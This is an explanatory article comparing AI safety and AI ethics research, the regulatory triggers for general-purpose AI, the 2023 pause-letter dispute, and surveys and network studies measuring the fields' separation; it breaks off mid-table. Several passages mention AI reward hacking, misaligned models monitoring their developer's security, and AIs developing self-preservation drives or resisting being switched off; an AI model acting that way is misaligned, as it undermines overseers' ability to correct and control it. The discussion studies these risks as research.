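# AI risk research, AI ethics and regulation: the gaps between them, and the risks of general-purpose systems that use-based rules can miss

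## What do AI safety, AI ethics and use-based regulation mean?

Two groups of researchers study how artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people. *AI safety* researchers study how to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. *AI ethics* researchers study the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, mostly as people build and use it today. Lawmakers have also started to write rules for AI, and many of those rules apply to particular uses, such as hiring or lending, an approach called *use-based regulation*. But the most capable AI models are not tied to a particular use. The same model can draft a letter, find a flaw in a computer program and sort job applications.

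The remaining questions are how separate the two research fields are and which risks use-based rules miss in general-purpose AI. The answer to the first may affect the answer to the second. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that tensions between the fields increasingly shape which AI risks governments and companies prioritize or set aside.

### The two research fields

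AI safety researchers study what could go badly wrong with a highly capable AI system, and how people could find out in time. They ask whether a system pursues the goal its developers intended or a similar one that happened to score well in training. This is the problem of *alignment*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as how far an AI tends to use its abilities as people intend, or as their values and norms require. Researchers also ask how people can supervise a system whose work they can't check, and whether a model could help someone with bad intentions build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The most extreme concern is *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Much of this work is about harms that more capable systems might cause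 in the future.

Ethics researchers ask whom an AI system harms, who benefits from it and who answers for it. They study discrimination, loss of privacy, decisions for which nobody takes responsibility, and burdens that fall on some groups more than others. Their evidence often comes from products already in use. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite as examples a study that found unequal error rates in face-analysis software and another that found that a health-care algorithm in use referred too few Black patients. The field's outlook is usually called *sociotechnical*, meaning that harm comes from the whole setting in which people build and use a system, of which the model is only one part. The remedies therefore go beyond engineering, and Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mention regulation, institutional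 change and giving affected people a say in design. They also draw a useful, though a little too neat, contrast between the fields. When a system fails, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for the historical inequities that the system has absorbed and scaled up.

The border between AI safety and AI ethics depends heavily on how the two fields are defined. Silva and Oduro, who write as critics of AI safety, had to define both fields before they could count papers, and they call those definitions a design choice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include research on biased algorithms and privacy. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with expert advisers from more than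 30 countries, covered bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

Many people also work in both fields, at least loosely. Among 4,564 researchers with two or more relevant conference papers, Roytburg and Miller classed 51% as "mixed". However, they sorted people by keywords, and any mix of safety and ethics terms across a researcher's papers was enough. The fields do share some subject matter. Ethics researchers who work on *transparency* and safety researchers who work on *interpretability* are both trying to understand how models work, which nobody fully does. There is now a professional body with both fields in its name, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

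### Models, systems and what they can do

An *AI model* is the trained part of an AI product. For today's neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the plan for calculating with them). An *AI system* is a working product or tool made of one or more models, an interface and whatever else it needs, such as instructions, filters or access to other software. In 2023, GPT-3.5 was a model and ChatGPT was a system built on it. An *AI agent* is a system that can use tools and carry out long tasks with little human oversight. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also distinguishes models from systems, describing models as essential components of AI systems which "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

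The distinction between a model and an application built on it can determine who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the underlying model because components of the application had led the model to produce the material. In other cases the distinction causes problems. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let it return after OpenAI, its developer, added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but any personal data the model had absorbed may well have remained in it.

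A *capability* is something a model can do if someone tries to get it to, whether or not anyone intends that use. A *use* is what somebody actually does with the model. For example, a security team and a criminal hacker can use the same model to find weaknesses in software for opposite purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a model's capabilities now also depend a good deal on the software connected to it and the computing power available while it runs. Developers don't always know what a model can do, because some capabilities appear unexpectedly in training and tests before release can fail to reveal them.

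A *general-purpose model* is a trained model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. *Narrow* AI, by contrast, does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. People often call the most capable general-purpose models at a given time *frontier* models. The best-known general-purpose models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Image generators also count, and Bengio and colleagues include some models that predict the structure of proteins.

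### Providers, deployers and intended purposes

Some terms for the people involved also come from the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Eduverse's copy of the amended text still contains the definitions used here. In the European Commission's published version of Article 3, a *provider* develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the firm that sells the tool is its provider. If that firm built the tool on another company's language model, there are two providers, one for the model and one for the system.

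A system's *intended purpose* is the use the provider means it for, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Intended purpose differs from capability, because a provider can change the purpose by rewriting the manual without changing what the model can do. The Act uses the term *reasonably foreseeable misuse* for uses that go against the intended purpose but that predictable human behaviour may bring about.

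*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or lasting loss of human control. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a catastrophic risk can be an unlikely one. The threshold for "very large" is a matter of choice. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Silva and Oduro object to the usual way of drawing the line. They argue that racism against Black people has been catastrophic by any fair measure, and that classifying it as "bias" instead involves a judgment about whose harm counts.

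A related term, *systemic risk*, has two meanings in the literature. In the EU AI Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of AI adoption across a whole society, such as job losses. Below, the term has the Act's meaning.

### Three things a rule can attach to

Every AI law needs a trigger, some fact that brings a person or company under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare three:

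- *Use-based regulation* applies because of what somebody uses a system for, or means it for, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment.
- *Model-based regulation* applies because of a property of the model, most often its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training it.
- *Entity-based regulation* applies because of a fact about the developer, for instance that it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

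The $1 billion figure is Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustration. They favour the entity-based approach for the most advanced AI but do not think it should replace the other two everywhere. A single law can contain more than one kind of trigger.

A law's trigger is separate from the duties it imposes, though the two are easy to confuse. A law might apply to a company because the company has trained one very large model, and then require it to vet its staff for possible saboteurs, a duty unrelated to that model's properties. The three triggers also don't cover every possible target of regulation. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, go through seven groups of actors, from chip manufacturers and cloud companies to individual users. They advise lawmakers to work out as exactly as possible what the harm is and who is best placed to prevent it.

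### One model in three places

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. An employer uses the model to screen job applications, a criminal uses it to attack a computer network, and the company's own engineers use it to write code. In each case, one can ask who the deployer is, what the intended purpose is, and who could have prevented any harm.

In the employer's case, a software firm built a recruitment tool on the company's model and sold it to the employer. The firm is the provider of the system and the employer is the deployer. The tool's intended purpose, described in the firm's instructions, is to rank applicants. The tool might mark down women who have taken time off to raise children. The firm could have caught this by running matched applications through the tool before selling it, or the employer could have caught it by having a recruiter read a sample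 of the rejected applications. The company that trained the model could perhaps have made it less biased in general, but it has never seen these applications and may not know that the employer exists.

The criminal uses an ordinary subscription to the company's coding assistant to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network and write a program that exploits them. Bengio and colleagues report that real criminal groups and state-linked attackers are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. The criminal may or may not be a "deployer" under the Act. A gang that lives from extortion might fit the definition, while a teenager acting out of boredom would fall under the exception for personal use. Both are unlikely to read the instructions for the system. The assistant's intended purpose is to help with programming, so the attack is a misuse, though probably a foreseeable one.

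The hospital could have prevented the attack by repairing its software in time. The company could also have prevented it by training the model to refuse such requests, watching for suspicious accounts, or restricting who could use the model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their latest models to selected organisations because the models were so effective at both attacking and defending computers. The company would have had far less control over the outcome if it had published the model's parameters for anyone to download, since users can remove the safeguards from such a model and nobody can recall it.

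The last case is *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the model. This is already routine. Sexton reports that AI wrote nearly 100% of the code for two agent products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The company is then both developer and deployer, which the Act's definitions allow because a provider can put a system into service for its own use. The intended purpose, writing software, is about as harmless as any, and there may be no sales material or customer instructions that state it.

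The harm might be a security hole in the software that protects the company's most valuable secrets. It might also come from a model whose aims differ dangerously from its developer's. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using such a model to build new models or to monitor its own security, so that one failure carries over into everything built afterwards. There is no employer or software vendor to catch the mistake, and no customer to complain. Unless the company lets outsiders look, only its own staff could have prevented the harm.

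## Why did the two research fields develop apart, and what do they dispute?

AI safety research began with philosophical arguments about machines more intelligent than people, while AI ethics research began with software that companies and governments were already using to make decisions about people. Researchers in the two fields drew on different disciplines, met in different places and had different funders. By 2023, some of the best-known researchers in the two fields were criticizing each other in public.

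### How AI safety research began

The worry behind AI risk research is older than the field itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that could design better machines would start a rapid chain of improvement. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reviewed two recent predictions that AI will destroy humanity or make it obsolete, and traced both to Good and to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The argument is that AI will improve itself faster and faster, become far more intelligent than any human, and then pursue aims that prove fatal to people. El Louadi is a sceptic, but many people who accept the argument would describe it in much the same way.

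Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety research to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so people need to work on alignment before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects any superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Neither could test these claims, because nothing like a superintelligence existed.

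With *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues gave researchers something they could test. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when, for example, designers specify the wrong objective or take too little care over the learning process. They then picked five problems for experiments:

- *negative side effects*, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal, like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase
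- *reward hacking*, or scoring well without doing the job
- *scalable oversight*, or supervising a system when checking all its work would cost too much
- *safe exploration*, or trying new actions without doing anything disastrous
- *distributional shift*, or coping with conditions unlike those in training

The old fears are still visible in this list. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects with Bostrom's story of an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and scalable oversight with the problem of supervising a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues also wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they called accidents "another class of problem" and left fairness to other researchers.

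Much of the field's money and many of its recruits came from *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Many effective altruists are *longtermists*, who give great weight to people who may live in the far future. If humanity's future could be very long, extinction would be an enormous loss, and even a small reduction in its probability would be worth a lot. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to the movement, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Safety teams also formed inside DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic, where researchers could work directly on the most capable models. The field had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that its newest work often came out as preprints and blog posts.

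Some researchers in the field thought AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without ever reaching human level.

### How AI ethics research began

From 2014, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists met at workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Two conferences followed in 2018, FAccT (its current name, taken from the same three words) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Roytburg and Miller trace the field's ideas to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, disciplines whose scholars regularly ask who holds power and who is harmed by it.

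Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades* at the first FAccT conference. They tested three programs, already on sale, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Anyone with the photographs could repeat the test.

In 2021 *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues, warned that large language models use a lot of energy, are trained on too much text for anyone to check, and produce fluent output that readers mistake for understanding. Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her position in a dispute with the company over the paper. She said that Google had fired her, while Google said that she had resigned. The dispute reduced ethics researchers' trust in company laboratories.

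### What the ethics guidelines covered

Meanwhile, companies, governments and professional bodies were writing dozens of ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. "Harm" mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, although some documents mentioned hacking and cyberwarfare. None of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues identified is about how general or how capable a system is.

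Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, reported that none of 22 major guidelines discussed *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a 2019 preprint covering 21 guidelines, he had called the omission of malevolent AGI and existential threats their "most striking aspect". By 2020 he thought the omission could be justified because the technology was "purely speculative". He added that many AI researchers took the danger seriously, and that guidelines could therefore discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research.

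Hagendorff's finding is overstated, because his own sample included the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", principle 22 calls for strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself, and principle 23 is about superintelligence. The sample also included OpenAI's charter, which is entirely about AGI. Hagendorff generally counted a topic only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, but he waived that rule for very short documents, and the Asilomar principles are 646 words long. It would be fairer to say that general and future systems concerned a few organisations close to safety research and hardly anyone else. A legislator who read the guidelines for ideas in 2019 would have found a lot about discrimination and privacy, but very little about how to handle a model with no particular use.

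### The pause letter and the reply

The split became public in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for outside audits, new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

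The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence of "profound risks to society and humanity". On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported the letter's call for watermarks and agreed that decisions about AI should not fall to "unelected tech leaders", but dismissed much of the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that the signatories had ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. The laws they asked for would require companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output.

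The charge that the letter addressed none of these harms was a little unfair, because the signatories asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda or take over every job, and they demanded watermarks to address synthetic media. But they did not mention the workers or the data, and the prospect of "powerful digital minds" alarmed them most. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

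Two months later, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Safety researchers could point out that even the people building the technology were worried. Critics saw the same signatories as a reason to suspect that talk of extinction served the companies' interests.

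### What they disagree about

Much of the dispute is about what causes harm. Safety researchers tend to think a system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, whoever owns it. Gebru and colleagues hold that harm follows from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applies a similar criticism to the 2016 list, in which Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the technical process something went wrong. The later paper matches three of their problems with real cases and looks for what such a scheme leaves out. The scheme has no obvious place, for instance, for a manager's decision to release a product too early.

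Someone who blames a model's capabilities for harm will want laws that regulate models, while someone who blames institutions will want laws that regulate companies and their customers. But both causes can be present. In the earlier example, the criminal who attacked a hospital's network needed a model that could find the weakness and a company that let him use it.

The two fields also disagree about evidence for harms that have not happened. Ethics researchers can audit a product and count its errors, but there are no AI-caused extinctions to count. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm. A 2024 article, *Big bang, low bar*, responds with the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of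 ten million deaths has the same expected toll as the certain loss of 10,000 lives.

The probability is hard to estimate. One AI researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while another, Yann LeCun, puts it at practically zero. With estimates this far apart, the multiplication can support almost any policy. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents this as a danger in itself, because people can use an uncertain future to justify sacrifices now. One of its examples is a 2023 text that calls any slowing of AI a form of murder because AI could save lives. That argument favors building faster, the opposite of what the pause letter's signatories wanted.

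However, some of the evidence is available before a catastrophe. Developers can test whether a model can break into a computer network, and criminals are already using general-purpose AI, as Bengio and colleagues describe.

The fields also disagree about whose harms should come first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) criticizes both sides from the perspective of the global South. The paper doesn't dismiss existential risk, but it objects to ranking it first and asks whose livelihood is at stake in that fear. It also argues that the usual list of immediate harms fits poorer countries badly, citing misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. A safety researcher could correctly reply that a global catastrophe would kill people in Kenya too, but that doesn't settle how much of this year's budget should go to each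 problem.

Finally, they disagree about how well AI works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that policymakers, companies and even critics too readily assume that AI products do what the seller claims. Many don't, and debating the ethics of these products as if they worked misses that more basic problem. Gebru and colleagues showed a similar suspicion when they wrote of "so-called AI". Safety researchers, by contrast, worry about systems that are very good at pursuing a goal.

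By 2026, Raji's argument was hard to apply to the best general-purpose models, some of which were so good at hacking that their developers restricted access to them. The argument still holds for many products, because a firm can use an excellent model and still build a useless recruitment tool.

### A survey of why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning what they believed about advanced AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them show the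 pattern:

| Statement, shortened | All who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
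| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might resist control. The groups in the table disagree much more about whether an off switch would solve the problem than about whether such drives will emerge. Many respondents had mixed feelings. Since 77% thought that researchers should be concerned and 43% thought that the risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have believed both.

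Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. He asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

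The correlations are weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts (three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article) and found no clear change of opinion. But only 87 people continued after the reading, or about 22 per text.

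The sample had only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People interested in the subject may also have been more likely to answer. The answers predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so the share who thought AGI too distant to worry about may well have fallen from 42%.

None of the nine statements in Field's survey was about discrimination, privacy or labour, so the survey does more to explain why technical researchers disagree about catastrophe than why safety and ethics researchers disagree with each other. Respondents who saw AI as a tool also tended to want AGI sooner, whereas Gebru and colleagues object to the race to build it, so it would be a mistake to count Field's sceptics as ethics researchers.

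### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of AI safety often argue that attention, money and talent are limited, and that spending them on speculative disasters leaves less for helping people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", meaning that fairness is postponed until the catastrophic risks have been dealt with.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. The researchers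 had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper style so that only the content would differ. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study the same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points.

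The one result that favoured the critics came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and was probably noise. People in every group of that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

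This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the critics' main concern, which is competition for scarce resources. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice and a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

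At least one institution has changed its focus. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy and copyright from its 2026 edition. That one decision doesn't show that anyone else did less about bias, but a survey of the public would never detect this kind of shift.

Some safety campaigners have their own reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. They write that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization. They work for campaign and communications groups, so they have a professional interest in the findings.

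### Does ethics research give engineers enough to act on?

Engineers have their own complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Even if a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" is right, a programmer may not know what to change in a model to meet it.

The guidelines support this complaint. Jobin and colleagues found that many principles had no matching practical requirement, and that some conflicted with each other. For instance, larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but they conflict with giving people more control over their data. Hagendorff found technical explanations in only two of the guidelines he reviewed, and few even in those. He also describes a 2018 experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to make software-related ethical decisions. There was no statistically significant difference between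 the answers of those who had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and those who had not.

The complaint is fair to many of the guidelines, but much less fair to the ethics researchers who measure things. Hagendorff himself observes that the most popular principles, such as fairness and privacy, are the ones for which engineers have already built technical tools. As an example of ethics that developers can use directly, he cites a proposal by Gebru and colleagues for datasheets, which record a dataset's origin and suitable uses. *Gender Shades* was just as specific, since it showed three companies which faces their products got wrong.

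### Are there really two camps?

In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that it is a mistake to see the two communities as opposing camps. They describe a stereotype of each community and a list of grievances between them, drawn from the press, blogs and social media. They argue that the communities share more goodwill than the stereotypes suggest, and that opinions about AI are too varied to fit on two sides. They also concede to critics of AI safety that companies can exploit stories about powerful, uncontrollable AI for profit, whether or not the stories are true.

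Bristow and colleagues worry that the picture can be self-fulfilling. Political scientists call it *sorting* when people's opinions come to line up with their group's. As sorting advances, people on each side meet fewer people who agree with them on some things and disagree on others, and stereotypes become easier to believe. Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic as cases where this kind of division weakened the public response.

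Work that fits neither camp is easy to find. Müller's (2020) encyclopedia entry, *Ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics*, treats superintelligence as a topic in AI ethics alongside privacy and bias. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), presented at the ethics conference AIES, argues that present-day systems could add to existential risks from other sources. The pause letter cites this paper in the same footnote as *Stochastic Parrots*. Seven months after that letter, the Future of Life Institute published another with the youth organisation Encode Justice, calling for US policies against both present harms and emerging threats.

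Sources such as blogs and social media probably overrepresent the angriest people, which would make the conflict look worse than it is. But goodwill doesn't guarantee collaboration, since a researcher can take both kinds of harm seriously and still read, cite and write with people from only one field.

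## How separate are the two fields when measured?

Researchers have measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics by counting co-authorships and by reading papers to see whether they discuss the other field. Both methods show a gap, but some of the headline numbers are weaker evidence of it than they seem.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in twelve conference series. Four of the series are general AI conferences such as NeurIPS, five cover language processing, and three are the specialist venues FAccT, AIES and SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning).

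They narrowed this collection in two steps. A paper first had to match at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or one of 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". That left 11,831 papers. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a sample of 120 decisions, the model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

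Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the number of keywords it matches from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, pooling all of each author's papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors.

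The main measure of separation is *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same field. Interpreting that share requires knowing what chance alone would produce. Six safety researchers and four ethics researchers can form 45 pairs, of which 15 are safety–safety and 6 are ethics–ethics, so random pairing would put 47% of ties within a field. If the actual share is 80%, these researchers strongly prefer to work within their own field. But with nine safety researchers and one ethics researcher, 36 of the 45 pairs are within safety, so chance alone would produce a share of 80%.

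Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of ties were within a field. The two fields have similar numbers of ties, so about 51% would be within a field by chance. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

### How much does the scoring explain?

A problem with these figures is that the published definitions make a tie between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author impossible. If the two write a paper together, its single score can't be both 1 and 0, so at least one of them is no longer pure. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100% regardless of who worked together.

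Since the reported figure is 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller must have sorted the authors by some other rule. If 73.5% of safety authors' ties stay within safety, there are 2.77 safety–safety ties for every cross-field tie. The ethics percentage likewise gives 2.14 ethics–ethics ties. The overall share is then (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%, which matches the reported figure. This calculation works only if there are two groups and no mixed one. Roytburg and Miller probably put each mixed author in whichever field supplied more of that author's keywords, but they don't say so.

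The 2,328 mixed authors, who use the vocabulary of both fields, make up 51% of the regular authors. The rest are 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. With that much overlap, "schism" seems too strong a word for the division between the fields.

However, a specialist can easily get a mixed score. If each paper had a one-in-ten chance of containing a keyword from the other list, about 41% of specialists with five papers would count as mixed. Such stray matches are quite likely, since the false-positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics when Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers. The language model later removed the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determine the scores of the remaining ones. "Testing", "validation" and "explainability" are on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about explaining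 loan decisions could count as either safety or ethics.

The scoring also pushes co-authors towards the same field. Two people with two papers each, one of them written together, share half of their record and would tend to get similar scores even if they had chosen each other regardless of field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled field labels, but shuffling also removes this similarity, so the comparison makes the real preference look stronger than it is. It would be better to score each author only on papers written without the co-author in question, which is possible because the code and data are public.

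A second network in the same study, where two papers have a tie if they share an author, avoids the problem. In this network, 71.2% of ties were within a field, compared with about 52% expected by chance. For safety papers the share was only 46.5%, so more than half of their ties were to ethics papers. A few very prolific people could account for many of those ties, but evidently some authors do publish in both fields. Researchers probably do prefer partners from their own field, though by less than a comparison of 83% with 51% suggests.

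Leaving out preprints may have the opposite effect and make the gap look narrower than it is. Roytburg and Miller excluded them because they aren't peer-reviewed and because the same work could be counted twice. But safety researchers often release their newest work as preprints. Two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while SaTML, the only other specialist venue, supplied 112. The missing safety researchers probably include many at AI companies and small nonprofits, who may have fewer ethics co-authors than the academics who remain in the sample.

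### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (In the abstract, the second figure is for 5% of papers, but in the table it is for 5% of authors.) Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few brokers.

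The comparison networks do not support this conclusion. In one, Roytburg and Miller kept every tie but assigned the field labels at random. In the other, they rewired the ties but kept each author's number of co-authors the same.

| Network | Chains through top 1% | Chains through top 5% | Top 5% after removal of 200 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 58.0% | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% | 47.5% |
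| Ties rewired | 38.3% | 77.0% | 18.3% |

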